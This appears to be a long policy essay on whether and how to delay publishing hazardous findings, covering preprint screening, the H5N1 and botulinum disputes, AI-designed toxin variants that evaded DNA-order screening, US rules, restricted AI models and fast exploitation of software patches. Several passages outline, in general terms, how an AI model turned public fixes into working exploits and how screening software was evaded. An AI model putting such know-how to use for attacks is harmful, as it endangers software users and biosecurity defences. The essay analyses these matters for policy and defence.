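The other two servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, explicitly screen for danger. If a volunteer at bioRxiv is worried about a paper, the staff discuss it and can consult the server's founders or outside advisers. They may return the paper to its authors to address the concerns, or decline it because it would be better released after peer review. About 5% of submissions fail to meet bioRxiv's criteria, counting all reasons. The medRxiv FAQ lists dual-use research of concern among the things the server screens for. The server accepts papers only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages.

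Much of this screening, however, is aimed at papers that are dangerous mainly if they are wrong. bioRxiv's example is a paper that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv's is one that might discourage people from following public health measures. Peer review is a sensible remedy for such papers, but with an information hazard, confirming that a dangerous method works does not make it safer. Sending the paper to a journal helps only if the journal also considers how people could misuse it.

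Neither biology server lets authors choose a posting date or request an embargo. They give no reason, but one is probably that a hazard delay is useful only if someone warns the defenders and follows their progress, and a preprint server has neither the contacts nor the staff to do this. Another is probably that an author who wants a delay can just submit later. Posting, however, is almost irreversible. Authors can withdraw a paper from medRxiv, but the original stays readable, and the server has only extremely rarely removed papers for legal or safety reasons.

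Scientific journals' fixed-date embargoes apply to the press. A journal sends reporters an accepted paper some days early if they agree to publish nothing before a set time, which lets them check the story without racing each other. This delays news coverage but does not reduce any hazard from the research. Many journals accept papers that have already appeared as preprints, so anyone who wanted to misuse the method may have had it for months before the embargo began.

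### The biosecurity objection

The main objection to preprints in biology is that they let authors bypass the last people who might stop a dangerous paper. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink give an example from 2014 in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (*PLOS Biology*, 2022). Editors, authors and US government agencies agreed to remove information about the gene sequences of a new botulinum toxin from two papers before publication. If the authors had already posted preprints, that information would already have been public.

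Screening by the servers closes this gap only partly, because authors can choose where to post. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening or moderation before making a paper public. They also report that at least one paper bioRxiv turned down over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv. They suggest that servers require authors to declare that their work has no dual-use potential, and that when one server flags a paper, the others refuse it until it has passed suitable peer review. There are few major servers, so only a few would need to agree. They would also like risks to be assessed much earlier, when researchers design a study or apply for funding.

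Defenders of open science can reply that journals never did much to keep hazardous research from being published. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) report in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks. In the best-known disputes, including those over rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus and making horsepox from scratch, editors and advisers eventually chose to publish.

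The 2020 pandemic provided a second argument for open science. Chinese researchers quickly shared the genome of the new coronavirus, and scientists around the world used it to work on vaccines. medRxiv had previously declined papers on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it accepted work on the new virus because researchers needed to know about its variants quickly. A fixed delay would have held back a very large number of people working against the virus while it was already spreading.

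I think the reply defeats the case for a general delay, but not the case for screening a small number of papers more closely. Smith and Sandbrink themselves expect openness in most biological research to improve our defences. They worry about the exceptions, and the botulinum case shows that review before publication sometimes catches one.

The servers' published rules have changed little since their article. bioRxiv and medRxiv published their screening procedures two months later and kept them when they moved to a new nonprofit, openRxiv, in 2025. According to *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal to give the servers more help with such screening, Richard Sever, a co-founder of both, has said that it "already happens to an extent" and that they are in regular contact with arXiv.

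Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, argue that bioRxiv has not meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since generative AI arrived. They collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from US and international control lists, which left 2,361 papers. They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to score the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of dual-use content. It gave 232 papers an average score of at least 3 on one or more signs.

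If the sample is typical, that is about 1% of everything on the server. But this is weak evidence of danger, because no panel of experts checked the results at scale and a second model gave the selected papers average scores only about a sixth as high. The researchers also stress that the scores don't measure whether anyone could use a paper to cause harm.

They recommend open summaries of research and controlled access to the riskiest methods. This fits poorly with their evidence, which comes entirely from titles and abstracts. If the titles and abstracts are harmless, the count of 232 overstates the problem, and if they are harmful, an open summary would spread the harm. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* offers a more careful version, with criteria for redacting or delaying specific details of a method when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate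 disclosure. Under such a rule, researchers could publish most of a paper immediately, and only the withheld details would need a release date.

### What AI conferences ask of authors

The machine learning community has tried to build its own checks at the point of publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and a year later it introduced a checklist covering ethics and reproducibility. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) went further, with six recommendations. It asked researchers to report the likely consequences of their work and the computing power they used, and to make it normal to discuss those consequences. It asked research leaders to review risks earlier and to praise people who point them out. It also recommended that conferences assess how seriously authors had considered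 the consequences, and set up a separate review for papers that might be too dangerous to publish in full.

The options in that separate review included delaying a paper, redacting it, releasing it in stages and giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI wanted to keep this review apart from ordinary peer review because judging a paper's consequences and finding ways to reduce the harm take different expertise from judging its scientific merit. It also warned against basing the decision only on the dangers that authors describe, since authors who fear rejection may play them down. It admitted that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is withholding details for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

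In the code of ethics for its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but sets no waiting period for hazardous findings. Ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, and the conference rejects papers on their advice only in rare cases of gross violation, as NeurIPS explained in its May call for volunteers.

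Under the code, authors should handle security flaws by following the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This gives the owner control of the timing, which Schneier's researchers were fighting, and the code offers no guidance on a weakness that has no single owner. Authors should also supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, so an author who withholds a dangerous detail has to reconcile that decision with the need for reproducibility.

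Security conferences have more experience with such cases. *Ethics and Etiquette*, from the 2026 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, gives separate guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, taken largely from IEEE S&P, another security conference. Authors must show clearly that their work meets ethical standards, and the organizers may reject a paper that raises serious concerns.

However, no conference can delay a finding that is already public. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints, so people who could misuse a paper may see it before the ethics reviewers do. Smith and Sandbrink found the same problem in biology, and it is worse in AI because arXiv doesn't ask about hazards.

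### Safety findings and automated AI research

There is a further reason to publish safety findings immediately. A method for detecting deceptive models, for example, is most useful when every developer has it. When a second company adopts the method, its users gain protection and the first company loses none. Wide use also shows whether the method works on models other than its inventor's, which the inventor can't find out alone. Attackers may still learn to evade the detector, but in many cases the inventor could publish how it works and withhold only the details that make evasion easy.

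In 2026 this argument arose over research on automating AI research. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to help build the means to slow such automation through international coordination. Fist and Khan's group examined the employees' reasons in a longer report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), and concluded that a proper assessment would require more than open letters and companies' private studies.

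Fist and colleagues therefore want the companies to publish much more about what drives AI progress, which research tasks AI can do, how far each company has automated its own research and how it manages the risks. Their proposal draws partly on *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026). Fist and colleagues expect outside scientists to use the information in work on alignment and security. They argue that most leading companies in the US and China probably understand the general science already, so publishing it would do little to change who is ahead. If they are right, secrecy mainly keeps the information from outside scientists who could help.

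Some of this information is also much safer to publish than the rest. A company can disclose how much of its research AI performs while revealing very little about how to copy that research, so it is hard to justify withholding the figure as hazardous. A new training method is a capability finding, even if safety researchers would also like to read it, because it can be useful to a rival on the day it appears.

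The METR employee would go further and let everyone see nearly all AI research, including training code and experiments. This proposal is part of a plan for a US-China agreement under which each country could see the other's work and negotiate a ban on anything too dangerous. The employee admits that it would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead. Without such an agreement, nobody could stop a dangerous line of work after everyone had read about it, so the proposal gives little support to publishing capability findings today.

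Fist and colleagues make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that companies outside the US can't yet match. They don't suggest a date or condition for publishing these later.

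## The case for holding back without a date: dual-use biology and restricted access

Biologists have argued about open-ended withholding for longer than AI researchers have. A software maker can usually patch a flaw within months, but a new vaccine can take years. Supporters of open-ended withholding therefore think publication should wait until a condition is met, such as the development of an effective treatment, rather than until a set date.

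The calculation in the first section shows when this could help. Suppose again that secrecy fails at an invented rate of 0.4 a year, but that defenders may need much longer than six months to prepare.

| Average time defenders need | Chance they finish in time with a one-year deadline | Chance they finish in time if publication waits for them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 76% | 83% |
| 2 years | 33% | 56% |
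| 5 years | 15% | 33% |
| 20 years | 4% | 11% |

If defenders work quickly, delaying publication until they finish is little better than a one-year deadline. If they need five years, the delay more than doubles their chances of finishing before the secret gets out, but they still fail two times out of three, because the secret lasts only two and a half years on average. A slow defence therefore justifies withholding without a date only if the secret is also likely to last. If secrecy failed at a rate of only 0.05 a year, defenders who need five years would finish in time 80% of the time if publication waited for them, against 18% with a one-year deadline. Biologists who favour withholding are betting that their findings will stay secret this well, since relatively few people have the skill and equipment to repeat them. If no defence ever arrives, the delay becomes permanent.

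### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. Both teams had made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people.

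The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish. The members deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone recreate the viruses. The government announced this advice on 20 December. It was non-binding, as Avian Flu Diary's *NSABB Recommends Limiting Details In Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Research* (2011) noted, but the journals held the papers while the argument went on. Besides bioterrorism, the board feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely, according to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity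 Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The board's advice could protect the experimental details, but not the finding that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, and the board itself wanted the world to know the finding. It intended the full data to go to people with a legitimate need, but nobody had a system for deciding who those people were or for sending them the data securely.

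On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to give governments and institutions time to discuss the risks. The pause eventually lasted a year, but it delayed research rather than publication and had no effect on the two finished papers.

The board changed its advice after a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. They then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. The director of the National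 Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April, as The Scientist reported. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June, about five and seven months after the board first advised against publication.

The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters interpreted Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper could still be used directly to cause harm. They doubted that surveillance systems were good enough to make use of the mutation data soon, and warned that too much attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones in nature.

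Supporters of openness see the episode as proof that the alarm was premature. Fuller discussion made the papers look less dangerous and more useful, and health officials who might have used the data had lost months. Supporters of restraint point out that the board never rejected withholding in principle. It still wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out any information that would let someone build a virus both lethal and airborne, and a third of the voting members would have withheld his data altogether.

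Neither side can show that the delay changed the risk of an attack. Nobody had made publication conditional on a vaccine or any other defence, so the delay was not giving time for one to be prepared. The time was spent mainly on finding out how dangerous the papers were, which was worth knowing, but a confidential review could have established this before the dispute became public. The absence of any known attack since then is weak evidence for openness, because biological attacks are rare whatever scientists publish.

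All the members agreed on the need for a secure way to share such findings with people who could use them. Without one, the board had to choose between full publication and a redaction that would also keep the details from many defenders.

### A delay with a condition: the botulinum sequence

The botulinum papers mentioned in the previous section, published online in October 2013 and in print the following year, had a much clearer condition for release. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and existing antitoxins did not seem to work against this one. The researchers withheld the toxin's gene sequence until someone could show that a treatment worked.

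The need for an antitoxin was a better reason to wait than the general fear of misuse in the H5N1 case, because a laboratory could test whether an antitoxin neutralized the toxin and outsiders could check the result. The US agencies that had agreed to the redaction included people whose job was to prepare treatments, so some supporters of the delay could work on a treatment in the meantime.

The sequence became public within about two years. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin against type A neutralized it. More specialists might have noticed the resemblance sooner if they had seen the sequence, so the secrecy may have delayed the result that was supposed to end it. When a delay depends on a test, the people able to do the test need early access to the material.

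### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A more recent case combined a condition for publication with restricted access afterwards. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check orders for genes that encode dangerous proteins. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that this software often missed. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz wrote their first technical report on the flaw that October, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's website.

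In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says his team then followed the example of software security. For ten months it worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and others on ways to test and improve the screening tools. It announced the flaw only after the repairs were widely adopted.

Before the patches, results varied by tool. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the tools, recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that when he ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through it, it caught almost none. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that some tools could not reliably detect such variants, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a 2024 preprint of the study. After the patches, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants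 that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that the same team later gave four patched tools a harder test. Two passed without changes, and the other two did better after upgrades.

The 97% figure depends on those predictions. The team made none of the proteins, so it's unclear how many variants would have been harmful. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* also quotes James Diggans, of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If he is right, keeping the flaw secret prevented few attacks during those months, but it also did little harm. The repair will matter more if attempts become common.

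The case also weakens the claim that biology has no patches. The toxins are no easier to treat than before, but a small number of companies make physical genes from digital designs, and they could update their software. This looks more like coordinated disclosure than like the H5N1 dispute. The process worked without a fixed deadline partly because several of the people repairing the tools had also co-written the study, so they had their own reasons to finish and publish.

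When *Science* published the final paper in October 2025, the team still withheld some data and code. The government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts it had consulted disagreed about what to release. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others feared that full release would help attackers. The team settled on several tiers of access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Low-risk summaries are in one tier and the most sensitive software is in another. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

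This is close to the system the NSABB wanted in 2012. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. The rules allow IBBIS to release the material to everyone "when risks subside", and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes.

That condition is much vaguer than the one for announcing the flaw. Anyone with the right data could test whether the patched tools detected the variants, but it's hard to say what would show that the risks had subsided enough. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. This protects researchers' access if interest fades, but IBBIS will never have to decide about full release because funding has run out.

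### What US rules now require

American policy mostly acts before publication, by deciding which research the government will fund. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. The order also called for replacing a 2024 dual-use research policy, which was about to take effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from May and June 2025 on carrying out the order. The White House missed its own deadline for the new policy, as Reason (2025) reported.

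The new rules finally appeared in July 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research abroad that involves countries, institutions or people on a government list. An independent panel must first review any project that might produce a dangerous result and confirm that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who find that their work may have crossed the line must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

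The policy says little about publication. A project's safety plan may include warning journal publishers before submitting a paper, and a funder can set conditions on how researchers share information. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks them to identify such research. The policy encourages journals to consider stricter review, but it sets no waiting period and creates no system for restricting access to results, so editors who received an H5N1 paper today would still have to decide how to handle it.

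Supporters of this approach can argue that if an experiment is never done, there is no finding to embargo. In 2012 the NSABB urged researchers and funders to deal with dual-use problems well before a manuscript is ready. But cancelling an experiment also gives up whatever defenders might have learned from it. ASM (2026), the US microbiologists' society, objected that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, who thinks the outcome could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply the policy.

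Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a listed country, institution or person. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will instead monitor AI in biology. A study like Microsoft's could therefore go ahead much as before, and its authors would still have to design their own disclosure plan.

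On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy (described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*) that further strengthens the screening of DNA orders, the defence that Microsoft's study tested. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone receiving federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders with software that NIST has verified. NIST will also run tests that imitate attackers. The policy doesn't cover private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still skip the screening. An attacker needs only one such supplier, so someone who finds a flaw in the screening and waits for a patch to be "widely adopted" would have to decide whether this gap matters.

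### Graded access to data and tools

Other proposals would restrict the data used to train AI models. A model trained on many harmless-looking measurements of viruses might learn to predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous, even if no person understood the pattern. Each paper could be harmless on its own, so a journal's review would miss the problem.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that Congress could establish a process for deciding which sensitive US biological datasets should be available only to approved users. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose controlling access to the tools themselves, with stricter limits for riskier ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares their plan with a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data. Each approach partly depends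 on the other, because restricting a tool achieves little if anyone can train a similar one on public data, and restricting data comes too late for any model already trained on it and free to download.

Sorting by risk also limits the burden on other researchers, because most data and tools can stay open. But a dataset's risk depends on what future models can do with it. A dataset that is harmless today may need stricter treatment later, after people have already copied it. Reviewers therefore have a reason to start with tight restrictions and relax them later, although doing this for every uncertain dataset would restrict data that sorting is meant to keep open.

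### Withholding AI research and models

Some AI developers have gone further than the biologists and declined to publish capability findings. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues noted in their 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, that Anthropic rarely published this kind of work because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had also suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end.

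They were concerned about more than a single attack. A new training method can help every competitor, including the least careful, and a closer race puts pressure on all of them to cut back on safety. Wasil and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose release probably helped others build similar models sooner. Unlike a software flaw, a faster race can't be fixed with a patch. A developer could set other conditions for publishing, such as rivals already knowing the method, but by then publication would mostly benefit outside researchers, who needed it earlier.

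Wasil and colleagues also argue that a developer should lean towards withholding a finding when it is unsure, because it can publish later but can never take back what it has published. This is a good reason to pause for review but a weaker one to wait for years, because delay has irreversible effects too. Safety researchers cannot recover the time they spent without the finding, and nobody can undo an accident that an outsider would have prevented.

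They acknowledge much of this drawback and also concede that concentrating power in a few companies could be undesirable if those companies prove irresponsible. Their proposals include a review board at each company with members from its safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks, and private repositories that record when researchers stored each finding. The time stamps would protect a researcher's claim to a discovery while others decided who could see it.

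Companies have since restricted access to whole models. By April 2026 the restricted models included OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, built for biological research, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) links the trend to worries about misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

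Whether restricted access counts as a delay depends on what the company would otherwise have done. OpenAI defended its approach by saying it could offer more capable systems to verified users sooner. Restricted access gives some defenders an earlier start if the company would otherwise have kept the model internal until it was safe for everyone, but it makes most defenders wait if the alternative was a public release.

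### Objections to an open-ended delay

Critics of open-ended withholding object that it never obliges anyone to release anything. The people in charge also have a reason to keep waiting, because everyone would see their mistake if someone misused a published finding, while few people would ever know what research or protection was lost by waiting too long. A vague condition such as "when risks subside" makes it easy to put off the decision indefinitely.

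Both famous biology cases ended in publication, the H5N1 papers within months and the botulinum sequence within about two years. But they are poor evidence that an AI company would release a finding once the danger had passed. The biologists wanted to publish, journals were waiting, and other scientists knew that something was missing. An AI company may face none of this pressure, especially if outsiders don't know that the finding exists.

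A better reply is to set a date for review instead of release, as in the periodic evaluation described in the first section. This helps most if those who want to continue the delay must justify it each time, and if an outside organization holds the material and can release it. Reviewers could still keep renewing the delay, but they would have to give reasons that others could examine.

Another objection is that restricted access gives an unfair advantage to the researchers whom gatekeepers approve. Vetted researchers can build on a finding while their competitors don't know what was withheld. An expert committee may also trust a well-known university more readily than an independent researcher, even if the independent researcher has a better idea for a defence. ThePrint warns that poorer countries could fall behind in innovation and preparedness without fair access to AI tools for biology.

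Unequal access can also harm the people who impose it. In December 2011 the WHO warned that the H5N1 research could undermine a new international framework on pandemic flu, in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Official Statements*. Under that framework, countries share virus samples and expect vaccines and other benefits in return. A country that supplies samples but can't see the results has less reason to keep supplying them. The NSABB's majority gave a similar reason for publishing. They feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful for public health.

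Supporters of restricted access reply that open publication also favours well-funded laboratories, which can exploit a public result much faster than poor ones, and that an attack could hurt countries with weak health systems most. They can also point out that the realistic alternative is sometimes complete secrecy, which excludes even more people. These replies justify having a gatekeeper in some cases, but they don't justify letting the finder be the gatekeeper. IBBIS's committee is an improvement because it can judge requests to see Microsoft's data without competing with the applicants. It uses affiliation as a criterion, which could still favour established institutions. Publishing the number of refusals by country and type of institution would help outsiders check whether it does.

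## Whether defenders can use the time

Delaying publication of a hazardous finding reduces risk only if defenders make repairs before the delay ends. Software makers can often do this within weeks, but many other defenders can't. In 2026, AI systems also began to find flaws faster than some software makers could fix them.

### Which findings favour defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask both which attackers could use a finding but not discover it and what defenders would gain from its publication. Defenders gain little if they already knew about the danger. They gain more if publication leads many people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and people can adopt it easily.

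Whether a delay helps depends mostly on whether a fix exists and how much it costs. A company can sometimes protect all its users by changing its website's code. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Some findings offer defenders almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

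AI researchers often borrow arguments from software security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning software makers about a flaw before publishing it. Its critics used the same comparison. One of two master's students who copied the model objected to a delay of several months because software embargoes often last only about a month.

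Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison fails because many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognize each other by voice. That habit is too useful to give up, and no company can change it for everyone.

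Software that detects AI-generated material offers only partial protection. Catching an AI-generated impersonation of a chief executive might require monitoring private calls and tolerating false alarms. When the team that built Grover, which generates false news articles, discarded the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

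Later events support their point about social habits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, as automated defences improved. Attackers turned to the telephone, and voice phishing rose to 11%, becoming the second most common way in. The callers didn't need synthetic voices, but the shift suggests that the habit of trusting a voice on the phone is harder to change than an email system.

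The contrast between AI and software has held up less well. A small number of companies made the DNA-screening repair in response to an AI finding, much as vendors patch software. Software has also become harder to fix than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed, because even an easy patch needs someone with time to write it. The right delay therefore depends more on the kind of repair a finding needs than on whether the finding concerns AI.

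### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured what attackers do before and after a software flaw becomes public. The study used records of files downloaded on 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. The researchers took malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before its flaw was announced, someone had been attacking the flaw while it was secret.

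The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Supporters of immediate publication can point to the ten months in which victims had no warning, but the number of attackers grew from a few to many once the flaws were public, which can be used to argue for delay. Harm rose less than the number of attacks did, though, because patches and antivirus updates block many attacks after a flaw is published. And since the study looked for flaws that attackers already had, it can't show how often a secret flaw remains unknown to attackers.

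Attackers now move much faster. Google's analysts put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means attacks began before the patch was available on average, though not necessarily in most cases, because a few flaws attacked months early can pull the average below zero.

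Other counts start from the day a flaw becomes public. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, when attacks on serious flaws began an average of three days after disclosure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws over a longer period. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of disclosure and another 27% within a week. All these figures leave out the far larger number of flaws that nobody attacks. Rapid7 counted only 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter.

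Defenders have become slower to fix flaws. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the typical organization had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, and that the average time to fix a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. Exploited flaws also overtook stolen passwords as the main way attackers got in. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI.

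It is uncertain how much AI has already sped up real attacks, though the laboratory evidence is much clearer. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. That is probably an undercount, since an attacker who used a model to write the attack code beforehand may leave no trace of it. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

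### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A software maker fixes a flaw by changing the faulty part of the program. An attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw from the changes, and write code that exploits it on machines still running the old version. Even when a publication delay gives the maker time to write a patch, the danger therefore often peaks between the patch's release and its installation.

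Turning a published fix into a working attack used to take scarce experts weeks. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the public fixes for 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. The model produced working attacks for eight, the first in under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had posted such fixes in its public source code a median of 19 days before shipping them to users.

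The model then tried 21 flaws in the core of Windows, working only from the compiled program. It produced eight attacks, at about $2,000 each, that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours to produce, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Microsoft's update service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

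Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to attract attacks, and Mythos could trigger 13 of them. Administrators who patch in order of such ratings may be leaving the wrong machines until last. However, the tests make attacks look somewhat easier than they are. The Firefox attacks ran against one component without the browser's other protections, and a real attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection.

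A simple calculation shows who loses most from the change. Suppose that machines install a patch at a steady rate, after *d* days on average, and that attackers have a working attack *x* days after the patch comes out. The average machine is then open to attack for

*d* × exp(−*x*/*d*) days

| Time attackers need | Exposure if installation takes 40 days on average | Exposure if it takes 4 days on average |
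|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 days | A few minutes |
| 3 days | 37 days | 1.9 days |
| 6 hours | 40 days | 3.8 days |

With these invented numbers, slow installers had already lost most of their protection when attackers needed three days, so cutting that to hours barely affects them. But it doubles the exposure of people who update promptly, who were almost completely safe before. A longer secret period before the patch doesn't change this unless the maker uses it to get the patch installed faster.

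### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a large-scale attempt to give defenders a head start by letting a selected group use its Mythos model early. When the project launched on 7 April 2026, the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked Mythos in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and test its guesses. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings,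 including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines remotely.

By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of its findings were still unpatched, but that is weak evidence about whether defenders could use the time, because people were checking each report before sending it and many maintainers had not yet heard about the flaws in their software.

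Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

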